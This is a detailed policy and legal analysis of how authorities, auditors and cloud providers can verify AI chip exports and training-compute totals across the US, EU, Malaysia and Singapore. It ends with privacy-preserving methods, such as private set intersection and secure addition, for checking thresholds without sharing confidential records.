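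The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Ansari's assessment also supports feasibility, so the more serious questions are probably about error rates and who would deal with the alarms.

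A former senior BIS agent predicted many false positives in Export Compliance Daily (2025) and recommended more end-use checks and better paper trails instead. If a million chips abroad reported once a day and 0.1 percent failed because of repairs or network faults, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a day, more than half the number of end-use checks it completed in all of fiscal 2025. BIS could reduce the burden by acting only when many chips at one site fail for several days, but it would then be slower to notice a small theft.

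Optional software avoids the political dispute, but operators with something to hide can decline to install it. A supplier could make installation a condition of sale, and an auditor could then ask where a chip went if it stopped responding.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a legal requirement for data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 are operating. The Digital Ministry is drafting a separate data-center bill, which should reach Parliament in 2027.

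Comparing imports with electricity use can reveal missing machines. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, each of which draws 2 kilowatts even when idle. Together, the servers would draw at least 2.5 megawatts when switched on. If the whole building never draws more than 1 megawatt, at least 750 servers are switched off, still in boxes or somewhere else, and an inspector can ask to see them.

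Power consumption can't give a reliable chip count, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, though either may draw less in practice. At full power, seven megawatts could supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. The B200s would have about 60 percent more total processing performance, so a regulator also needs to know the chip models. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

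The planned duty to declare GPUs covers only those subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That limits the burden but weakens the electricity test, because a building's meter measures the power used by declared and undeclared chips together. A site with many undeclared chips could therefore appear to have all its declared ones even if some were missing.

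Malaysia's government knows less about who uses the chips than about the chips themselves. In late November, the trade ministry did not yet have details of data center operators' customers in China and was gathering them. An analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) said that Malaysia had not previously required this information. Colocation operators, which supply the building and power for other companies' servers, may know little about the final users. A law that required operators to disclose only their direct customers would not identify the final users when the direct customer is a reseller.

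The ministry can act faster when it already has the names of the companies involved. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve them. An operator can follow that instruction only if it knows which of its customers are acting for those companies.

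### Singapore's checks

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against companies that break its own laws, for example by making false declarations. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the government knows exactly how advanced chips are deployed in data centers in Singapore. He has also offered to help with US checks there, as Singapore did for the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

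Most of the chips billed to Singapore are delivered elsewhere. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports that companies based in Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in early 2025, while physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent. Even perfect monitoring of the chips inside Singapore would therefore cover less than a twentieth of the value of sales billed there.

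This gap has an ordinary explanation, since global companies often centralize their billing. Singapore would also find a nominal intermediary hardest to assess here, because the company is registered and banks in Singapore while its supposed hardware is elsewhere. As in the Aperia case, Singapore then depends on other countries for evidence, which Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026). Singapore and the United States are now working out a mechanism for sharing information and for American enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

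Matching Singapore's and Malaysia's records would help immediately, because each country has only part of the evidence. If a Singapore company bought 500 servers for delivery to Malaysia, Malaysian import records should show 500 servers and a Malaysian data center should report them.

### What can AI safety regulators demand?

Safety regulators have powers over developers and their models but very few over the companies that supply the hardware. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to request a model provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever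 is higher, for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

An evaluation can help check a reported compute figure. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission's experts find that the model has 200 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the reported total works out to about 6.7 trillion training tokens. If the developer's data records show 15 trillion, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The parameter count is hard to falsify once the experts have the model, but they still depend on the developer's own records for the number of tokens.

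Article 91 requests go to the provider of the model, so the Commission can't use them to question a cloud operator that only rents out machines. It can ask the developer for its cloud contracts and invoices, but a developer that conceals one contract may conceal its invoices too. A cloud company that also develops models, such as Google, must answer questions about its own models, but that isn't a duty to identify its customers. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention searches of premises, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act expressly allows the Commission to inspect very large online platforms.

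California's SB 53 depends even more on what developers report. Its civil penalties apply to large frontier developers and reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A company that wrongly counts an affiliate's revenue as separate from its own would therefore appear to be exempt from both the penalties and the larger duties until someone establishes the true combined revenue.

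The law gives California's attorney general no special right to inspect a data center, but the office's general power to issue investigative subpoenas could reach a cloud operator's billing records. This may be the state's most direct way to check a compute figure against evidence the developer didn't write, though investigators would first need a reason to suspect the figure.

### Whistleblower channels

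An employee may know who really uses a group of servers, which authorities can't learn from a chip count or an electricity bill. The Aperia investigation in Singapore began with an anonymous tip. Whistleblowers could be similarly important for enforcing safety thresholds, where no goods cross a border.

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover an engineer at a cloud company or an accountant who sees revenue moving to an affiliate, but California's broader general whistleblower law may protect both. Anyone can report a critical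 safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, though an understated compute total does not by itself count as one.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the staff of contractors and suppliers. An engineer at a European cloud operator could therefore report that a developer's training run was larger than declared, even though the Act does not require the operator to report.

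The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which still needed the House's approval, would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. BIS fined the software company Cadence $95 million in 2025, and an award based on a fine of that size would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. Rewards this large would attract weak and self-interested claims as well as good ones, so investigators should use tips to find documents, not as a substitute for them.

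### What does each method verify?

| Method | Existence | Place | Quantity | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US end-use check | Yes, if officers test the machines | Yes, on that day | By count or sample | Only from records and interviews | Only from records and interviews |
| Chip location verification | Yes, for chips that reply | Approximate area | Number of chips that reply | No | No |
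| Malaysia's planned disclosures | Operator's report | Operator's report | Operator's report, with a rough electricity check | Perhaps direct customers | No |
| Singapore's monitoring | Chips in Singapore | Chips in Singapore | Chips in Singapore | Unclear for remote users | Unclear |
| European Commission's powers | The model, not the chips | No | Training compute, mostly from the developer's records | The developer | Yes, for the model under review |
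| California's attorney general | Only through an investigation | Only through an investigation | Only through an investigation | Only through an investigation | Only through an investigation |
| Whistleblower | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Often the best source | Often the best source |

Brightquay, the imaginary reseller in Osaka, would pass most of these checks. An officer would find all 1,000 H100s, the chips would reply from Japan, and the electricity use would fit that number of chips. The customer with a parent company in Shanghai would appear only in the access records or in what an employee told the authorities.

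BIS could learn more from the visits it already makes by picking a random sample of servers and asking who used them on earlier dates. An auditor can apply the same test to a chain of resellers. If the operator or the reseller refused to answer, BIS could rate the check as unverified and scrutinize that company's future license applications more closely. These steps wouldn't prove who used the servers, but a reseller could no longer pass the check just because the machines were there.

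## What may an auditor see, keep and pass on?

An auditor may normally see any record that the client is free to show, keep enough of it to support the audit's conclusion, and pass on very little without consent or a legal demand. Permission to see a record doesn't by itself give the auditor permission to keep it or pass it on. Reading a data center's customer list on a screen is access, and copying it into the audit file is retention. Searching that copy a year later for another client is a new use that needs its own justification. Sending the list to a regulator, another provider or a newspaper is disclosure.

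Confusing limits on access, retention and disclosure can end an audit early. A cloud operator might refuse to show its usage totals because US law restricts giving customer records to the government, although that law doesn't stop the operator from showing the totals to a private auditor. The auditor should ask which law the operator has in mind and which of the three it restricts.

### Professional duty and contract

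Accountants who follow the international ethics code must keep what they learn from a client confidential. They may disclose it if the law requires them to, if the client agrees and no law forbids it, or if they have a professional duty or right to do so. The code also lets an auditor report a suspected violation to an authority in the public interest, provided no law forbids the report. The American accountants' code is stricter and generally requires the client's consent unless a law or subpoena compels disclosure. An engineer who audits compute may be subject to neither code, so what the engineer may do depends mostly on the contract.

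The auditor's contract should specify who receives the report, what happens if the auditor finds a likely violation, and whether the auditor may answer an authority's questions. It can't override a valid subpoena, but it can require the auditor to warn the client before complying, where the law allows. The auditor's access to companies further down the chain depends on the audit rights in each contract.

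An auditor's client can disclose its own confidential information, but not always its customers'. For example, an operator that hires an auditor may need a reseller's permission to show the auditor the reseller's customer list if their contract keeps that list confidential. Many cloud contracts already allow disclosure to professional advisers who accept the same duty of secrecy, and using that clause is often the quickest solution.

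Retention rules can conflict. Under auditing standards, firms should normally keep their files for at least five years, and US export regulations require companies to keep export records for five years. But European data protection law requires them to delete personal data when the purpose no longer justifies keeping it. An auditor can usually satisfy both kinds of rule by keeping the calculation, its date and a reference to the source document, and returning copies of passports and customer lists.

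### Trade secrets and personal data

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A customer's compute total can qualify, because a rival that learned a developer had rented 20,000 chips for 90 days could estimate the size of the developer's next model and perhaps its release date.

American and European trade secret laws both make exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU's trade secrets directive excuses someone who reveals misconduct or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. Neither exception allows an auditor to contact a competitor merely because a customer looks suspicious, and neither overrides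 other confidentiality laws.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about people, such as a beneficial owner's home address or an engineer's log-in history, but not company data such as the number of chips rented. A provider can often justify an ownership check by its legitimate interests, if these outweigh the person's. It can't cite a US export rule as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because that basis requires EU law or the law of an EU member state. Under the regulation's preamble, reporting a possible crime to a competent authority in an individual case counts as a legitimate interest. It is uncertain how far this covers reports to an American authority, and sending the data to the United States also needs a lawful basis for the transfer.

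In practice, sending less data solves much of the problem. When a chip supplier asks about KYC checks, a German data center can say that an owner in Shanghai holds 60 percent of a customer, and describe how it checked this, without sending the owner's passport.

### Content and account records in US law

The main US statute on what cloud companies may disclose is the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, 2018). It applies to companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public. It distinguishes content, such as a customer's stored code, data and model, from account records, such as the customer's name, payment details and hours of use.

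A provider may not knowingly divulge content to anyone unless an exception applies. It can disclose content with the customer's consent, and it can disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. Under the U.S. Code (2010), it can also give law enforcement content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime. It can tell a government body about an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but a suspicious compute total would rarely qualify.

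Section 2702, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, lets a provider give account records to private persons but does not let it volunteer them to a government body unless an exception such as consent applies. A US cloud company may therefore have more freedom under this act to tell a competitor about a customer's usage than to tell BIS. Congress was mainly concerned with government access to private records.

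The government can still demand the records. The U.S. Code's *Required Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* lets it use a subpoena to get basic facts such as the customer's name, session times, types of service and method of payment. More detailed account records generally require a court order, a warrant or consent. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, BIS can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, so an operator that can't volunteer its records may be able to hand over the basic ones within days of receiving a subpoena.

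It is less clear how this 1986 law applies to renting AI chips. The statute covers "computer processing services", which fits cloud computing well. But a neocloud that negotiates separate contracts with four large developers could argue that it doesn't serve the public. No court appears to have decided whether a provider's conclusion that a job is training a model counts as an account record or reveals something about content. Until one does, a provider should treat its raw chip-hours as easier to disclose than an inference about what the customer was doing.

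Export rules can avoid the limit on volunteering records by collecting the information through private companies. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires a license applicant to give BIS a list of remote users with locations or parent companies in China, Russia and six other countries. The data center can give the list to the applicant, a private company, which can then file it. The data center's contracts and local privacy law may still limit what it can put on the list.

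### What authorities may do with the records

An authority that lawfully obtains a record also has duties of confidentiality. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, lets authorities request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data when they no longer need them. They may still exchange information and warnings with each other, and share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. Criminal-law duties to provide information still apply.

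Article 78 binds anyone "involved in the application" of the Act. That clearly includes the experts the Commission appoints, but it may not include an auditor whom a developer hires voluntarily, so the audit contract should impose the same duties.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detail on proceedings that could lead to a fine. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the European Commission must assess the expert's information security and consider any contracts the expert has had with model providers in at least the previous 12 months. A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even when a claim is valid, the Commission can disclose the information if there is an overriding interest in doing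 so, but it must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must wait at least another week before disclosing it.

Suppose a cloud operator voluntarily sends the Commission usage records showing that a developer understated its training compute. Under these rules, the operator thereby agrees that the developer may get access to the records if the case reaches preliminary findings. The developer would receive redacted versions of the documents the Commission cites. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, named in advance, could normally read the whole unredacted file but would be barred from showing it to the developer's staff. An operator that supplies the records on demand gives no such agreement, although the Commission may grant the same access. The Commission can't compel an operator that only rents out machines, so a cautious one may stay silent.

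California's SB 53 deals mostly with what developers publish. It lets a frontier developer redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor with access to both versions can check whether the descriptions are accurate. Even an unredacted report has limited value for auditing compute, though, because the law doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used.

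The redaction right doesn't cover everything that a developer gives the state. Martinez, in an article for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that it applies only to published documents, while developers often hold other companies' information under nondisclosure agreements. Incident reports, assessments of internal use and protected employees' reports are, however, exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. When signing a nondisclosure agreement, a developer's lawyers should settle whether it excuses the developer from including the partner's information in a filing. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop employees responsible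 for addressing critical safety risks from making protected reports.

US export filings are even more secret. The US Code requires the government to withhold license applications, required reports and investigation evidence from the public, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. In an older case on Justia, a free legal database, the Commerce Department refused to name export license holders, partly because the names could reveal competitively significant information. An auditor can't get a reseller's license file from BIS through a freedom-of-information request, but the statute doesn't stop the reseller from showing the auditor its own copy.

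Congress and GAO can see the filings. A congressional committee may publish confidential information only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. Enforcement agencies must give each other the information they need, and may share information with other agencies case by case. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile requires that reports to congressional committees name license applicants and end users, and give the date, location and result of end-use checks.

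### Who may see which record?

The table shows the usual position, and a contract or local law can change it.

| Record | Private auditor | Authority | Competing provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership papers | Yes, from the client or with the customer's agreement; data protection law covers the people named | By legal demand, or through a license application | Normally only with consent and a lawful basis for sharing personal data |
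| Contracts | Yes, if the client is a party and confidentiality terms allow it | From a party to the contract, by legal demand | No, because prices and terms are commercially sensitive |
| Invoices | Yes, under the audit contract | From the buyer or seller, by legal demand | No, for the same reason |
| Usage totals | Yes, from the operator if its contracts allow it | In the US, by subpoena, court order or consent, depending on the detail; in the EU, from the model provider | US communications law allows it, but contracts and antitrust law may not |
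| Code and data | Only with the developer's permission, usually under its supervision | In the US, usually with a warrant; in the EU, through a model evaluation | No |

Authorities and auditors can often get the fact they need from a less sensitive record. To learn who pays for 1,000 chips, an auditor needs the invoice and the bank statement but not the customer's code.

### One customer at three providers

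Suppose Calder, a US cloud provider, rents chips to a reseller, Tolland, whose customer is a developer, Wexley (all invented). Calder estimates that Wexley's job has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Calder's network records also show heavy, regular data exchange with sites that belong to two of its competitors. If Wexley is running a job of the same size at each competitor, the total across all three providers is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold. Wexley has published nothing about a frontier model.

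Calder should first save its records, then ask Tolland. Nothing in US communications law prevents a provider from questioning its own customer, and Calder's contract may require an answer. It can ask:

- who uses the chips and who owns that company
- whether the job is training a model, and whether other sites are training the same one
- how much compute the whole project has used, and whether Wexley has counted all of it
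- whether Tolland and Wexley consent to Calder comparing totals with the two competitors and answering questions from the attorney general

The last request is the most useful, because consent removes most of the confidentiality problems. Tolland and Wexley should both sign. Tolland is Calder's customer, but Wexley's information is also involved, and it isn't obvious whose consent the Stored Communications Act requires when a reseller stands between the provider and the user. Calder shouldn't open Wexley's files to look for proof, because the contract and trade-secret law probably forbid it, even though the act restricts what a provider discloses more than what it looks at.

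If Tolland refuses to answer, Calder can decide on its own not to add capacity or renew the contract. The refusal doesn't prove a violation, because Wexley may be training two separate models, or may have a transparency report ready for the day it releases the model, which is when SB 53 requires one.

Without consent, Calder can tell the California attorney general very little. SB 53 does not require Calder to report, and the Stored Communications Act bars it from volunteering Wexley's records. Calder's lawyers could describe the general pattern without identifying anyone, and explain what kinds of records a US provider keeps. If the attorney general then has a legal basis for a subpoena, Calder can hand over the basic account records, but it may need a court order to release the detailed network logs. If Tolland lied to obtain the chips, Calder might argue that it must disclose the records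 to protect its own rights. That argument is weak if Tolland has paid every bill and broken no promise to Calder.

The act allows Calder to give account records to the two competitors, but its contract with Tolland probably doesn't. If the contract permits sharing to investigate misuse, Calder could have an outside lawyer or other neutral party collect a customer identifier, the dates of the job and its estimated compute from each provider. The neutral party would report only whether the total compute exceeds 10^26. Calder shouldn't mention prices, spare capacity or when Tolland's contract ends, and the three providers shouldn't agree on what to do about Wexley. Cryptographic methods could replace the neutral party for part of this work.

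### Why banks can share more

Banks face the same problem when a customer spreads transactions across several of them, but US law gives them permissions that compute providers lack.

| Question | US bank | US compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Must it report a suspicion? | Yes, generally for suspicious transactions of at least $5,000 | No general duty |
| May it send the government customer records with a report? | Yes, and the law protects it from lawsuits | Usually not without consent or a legal demand |
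| May it share suspicions with a competitor? | Yes, about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, if both have notified FinCEN | No special permission or legal protection |
| May it alert the customer? | It may ask questions, but not reveal that it has filed a report | Usually yes, unless a court order or another law forbids it |

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law, permits banks to share suspicions with each other voluntarily. A bank must notify FinCEN, check that the other bank has done so, protect the information, and use it only for purposes such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account. The law then protects it from liability for sharing, including under its contracts with customers. Banks may not use this channel to reveal that either has filed a suspicious activity report. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows similar partnerships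 from July 2027, with supervision and data protection safeguards.

Section 314(b) doesn't cover cloud companies, but the bank that handles a reseller's payments may notice part of the same pattern. Since 2022, FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to flag suspected export-control evasion in their reports. So when an unexplained trading company pays for a reseller's chips, the reseller's bank can report it more easily than the operator can.

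Copying all the banking rules would be a mistake. Banks keep their reports secret because a customer who learns of one can move the money within minutes. A compute provider's records stay on its own systems after the customer leaves, so questioning the customer openly puts less evidence at risk. Asking is also often the only way to find out who is using the chips. Under the November 2026 export rule, missing answers can also delay a data center's next chip order.

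A government demand changes this, because courts can order a provider not to tell a customer about a subpoena or warrant. If Calder received such an order before questioning Tolland, its lawyers would have to approve any questions, since an unusual one could reveal the investigation.

### When does sharing become an antitrust problem?

Antitrust law becomes a concern when competitors exchange information that helps them coordinate prices, divide customers or jointly refuse to deal with someone. Two providers that tell each other they have checked a customer can easily end up agreeing not to serve it, which could be an unlawful boycott even if both wanted to prevent a violation.

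*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) dealt with a problem close to Calder's. Cement makers promised builders enough cement for a particular project at a fixed price. Some builders signed contracts with several makers, each for the whole project, and took the extra cement when prices rose. The makers shared details of these contracts so that they could refuse to deliver more than a project needed. The US Supreme Court found no violation of antitrust law, because the makers were protecting themselves from fraud and had not agreed on prices or output.

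The case only partly helps compute providers. Cement makers lost money when a builder lied, but Calder earns more when Wexley trains a larger model, and it is the state that doesn't know the truth. The Supreme Court has also since read the decision narrowly. In 1969 it condemned a price exchange among cardboard container makers, who had no comparable fraud to prevent. A court might accept preventing regulatory evasion as an equally good reason to exchange information, but no court appears to have ruled on this for compute.

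Another guide is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the EU Court of Justice accepted in principle that banks could share a register of borrowers' credit records, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which bank made a loan, and all banks had access on equal terms. For compute, a neutral party could meet the last two conditions, but the first is hard to meet because few companies can host the largest training runs.

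Some cloud companies also develop their own AI models or invest in developers, so they could learn from a usage total how far a rival has got. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these relationships. They expected oversight to have little effect on competition because it would cover only customers with jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That is reasonable for the largest training runs but fits the export rule less well, since renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour costs only about $13 million a year.

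Providers could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A letter would cost much less than a lawsuit, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or override confidentiality contracts. Only legislation could give compute providers the broad protection that banks have.

### Should more of this information be public?

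The case for wider disclosure begins with the concern that companies can use secrecy to delay an investigation. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 sets a high bar for regulators while letting companies obstruct access merely by claiming trade secrecy. This overstates the problem in one respect, because Article 78's "strictly necessary" test applies to what authorities request, not to what they may later disclose. The Commission's 2026 regulation also addresses part of the problem by letting the Commission demand a reason for each claim. But those procedures help only the Commission, and only in formal proceedings, so a private auditor may have no way to challenge a reseller's trade secret claim.

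Secrecy also protects authorities from scrutiny. Reporters traced the Shanghai servers through Chinese loan filings, whereas a US export filing about them would have been secret. If BIS doesn't act on a warning in a confidential file, the public can't know the warning existed.

Industry groups worry about the opposite risk. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the Commission's draft regulation allowed overly broad access to the file, including access without redactions. The adopted version still permits unredacted access, but only under the restrictions on outside lawyers and experts. They must also report certain job changes for three years after the investigation. The Commission may withhold a document in exceptional cases. These are serious safeguards, but an expert who has learned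 how a competitor trains its models will still have that knowledge afterwards.

Some good reasons for secrecy have little to do with commercial advantage. A list of data centers with chip counts and serial numbers would help thieves. Innocent customers could lose business if a provider published an unproven suspicion, and customers who expect leaks may move to providers that keep fewer records. An auditor would then have less to examine, even with wider legal powers.

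Most of the benefit would come from letting providers and authorities compare records, which doesn't require publishing them. A narrow law could allow compute providers to share customer identifiers and compute totals through a neutral body, and to send unresolved cases to a named authority. It should require deletion after a fixed period and give customers a way to correct errors. Without such a law, confidentiality rules written without compute in mind can keep three providers from comparing their records on a customer they share.

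The public could get statistics instead of files. From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports with anonymized and combined information about safety incidents and employees' reports. BIS could similarly publish how many data centers it checked for advanced chips in each country, and how many of those checks it could not complete. Outsiders could then judge how often BIS checks data centers without learning any customer's secrets.

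## Can compliance be checked without revealing confidential data?

Compute providers can find out whether a customer's combined use exceeds a threshold without showing each other their records. The simplest way is to let one independent auditor see all the records and report only the answer. Private matching, secure addition, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs reduce how much even that auditor sees. Each replaces some of the trust in the auditor with trust in something else, and none can correct false information a provider submits.

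Suppose providers A, B and C each serve a different customer, and all three customers have the same owner. The customers have used 40, 35 and 45 units of compute to train one model, where a unit is 10^24 FLOP. The total of 120 units exceeds a threshold of 100 units, or 10^26 FLOP. Contracts and antitrust law give each provider good reason not to show its figure to the others.

### An auditor in a controlled room

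The providers choose an auditor whom none of them controls, and agree in writing on the question, the records and the permitted answers. Each then brings its records to a room where the computer has no internet connection. The auditor matches the customers across the records, removes any double counting and adds the figures. Only one sentence leaves the room, stating whether the total exceeds 100 units. A second person checks this, and the providers then erase the computer.

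Governments already link sensitive records in a similar way, often through a national statistics office. Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector*, describe the procedure at a government body they worked with. A board that includes scientists, lawyers and privacy specialists approves the research question before any data moves. A trusted party then collects the records, links them and removes the identifiers before a researcher sees the result.

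*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. Because this is fairly invasive, the paper suggests limiting it to large customers in high-risk countries. Reporting would catch a training run split among several customers only if one auditor received the reports on all of them and knew that they had the same owner.

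A human auditor can notice things nobody thought to ask about, such as two supposedly unrelated customers with the same billing address. But the providers have to trust that the auditor is honest and the room is secure. Rival governments may not agree on an auditor. For them, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together.

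### Matching coded customer identifiers

The providers have to discover that they share a customer before anyone can add the figures. They could each convert their customers' tax numbers into codes with the same formula and compare the codes. This offers little protection, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit tax numbers. A provider could run them all through the formula in minutes and identify its competitors' customers.

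Private set intersection is a safer method, already used in industry, that reveals only the entries that several lists share. In LetheLink, a version built by Verslype and colleagues, each provider encrypts its information about a customer. A separate collector receives pieces of the key from every provider and can combine them only if all the providers have that customer. The collector can then read the information but doesn't learn the customer's identifier, and the providers learn nothing about each other's lists.

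With three providers and about 16.8 million records each, LetheLink took 312 seconds on a simulated local network and 386 seconds on a slower one. Lists of about 65,000 records took less than a second. Compute providers have far fewer large customers than that, so speed would not be a problem for them. The security proof assumes that the providers follow the procedure and that the collector does not collude with any of them. It still holds if the providers later pool what they learned or if the collector tries to cheat.

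LetheLink finds only customers that appear on every list, so a comparison of lists from A, B and C would miss a developer that rented from A and B but not C. To find it, the providers would also have to compare their lists in pairs. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that finds entries on at least a chosen number of lists and shows who holds them. With five parties, about 262,000 entries each and a minimum of three lists, the faster version took about 25 seconds.

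The faster version has two drawbacks for compute providers. One of the participants receives the result, so a provider would learn which competitors serve its customers. It also protects against collusion by at most two fewer parties than the minimum number of lists a customer must appear on to be found. Finding a customer who uses just two providers would require a minimum of two, which leaves no guaranteed protection. Yang and colleagues' slower version resists collusion by all but one of the parties. It took about 208 seconds when each list had 65,536 entries, compared with about 6 seconds for the faster version.

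LetheLink and the method from Yang and colleagues both need exact identifiers, so "Wexley Ltd" would not match "Wexley Limited". Verslype and colleagues note that approximate matching requires much more computation. A, B and C therefore need to agree beforehand on one identifier for the owner.

### Adding totals without revealing them

Secure addition hides each provider's figure by splitting it into random numbers, called shares. In this example, the providers keep only the last three digits of every sum. Each provider chooses two random numbers from 0 to 999, then calculates a third so that the three add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

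| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure (40) | 712 | 905 | 423 | 2,040 | 040 |
| B's figure (35) | 268 | 331 | 436 | 1,035 | 035 |
| C's figure (45) | 594 | 087 | 364 | 1,045 | 045 |
| Column total | 1,574 | 1,323 | 1,223 | 4,120 | 120 |

Each provider announces only the last three digits of its own column total: 574, 323 and 223. These add up to 1,120, and the last three digits of that sum give the combined figure of 120 units, which is above the threshold. B can learn nothing about A's figure from the 905 it received from A, because every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely.

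The exact total can still reveal a provider's figure. If only A and B took part, the total would be 75, so A could subtract its own 40 to find B's 35, and B could do the same to find A's. Better encryption can't prevent this, because the leak comes from the total itself. With three providers, B and C could pool their figures and subtract both from 120 to get A's 40.

Announcing only whether the total is above or below 100 reveals much less. A learns only that B and C together used more than 60 units. The providers keep their column totals secret and use them as inputs to a joint comparison. Each provider can add shares on its own computer, but the comparison requires the providers to exchange messages several times.

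Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot. If A had used 95 units and the answer was "below," A would know that the others had used less than 5. A provider could also narrow down the others' usage by repeating the calculation with different false entries, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one whole number among 128. The providers should therefore fix the threshold in advance and run the calculation only once per reporting period.

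A simple form of secure addition is already used for wage data in Boston. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage* explains that employers add huge random numbers to their pay totals. They send the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, which passes on only their sum. The university subtracts this sum to get the true combined total. The employers have to trust the university and the third party not to combine their data.

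The 2025 round covered 125,000 employee records from 101 organizations, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts has chosen the university to build a statewide version for mandatory wage reports. The method suits wages particularly well because a total for 101 employers reveals very little about any one of them. A total for three compute providers reveals much more about each, so the above-or-below answer matters more there.

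More general software can also do the comparison. Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026), in *CryptDough*, tested their system on a medical analysis with 64 X-ray images, 1,000 health records and 16,000 oxygen readings. The analysis took about a minute on a fast local network, under the assumption that all parties would follow the rules. On a slower network, with protection against a cheating majority, it took just over an hour, not counting preparation. Adding three totals and making one comparison would take far less computation.

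Security flaws are a more serious concern than speed. Other researchers found an attack on one of the four protocols that CryptDough uses, but Faisal and colleagues believe their version is not vulnerable. They also note that real deployments of such methods are few and mostly simple. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, attributes limited adoption to high costs and a lack of guidance on choosing a protocol.

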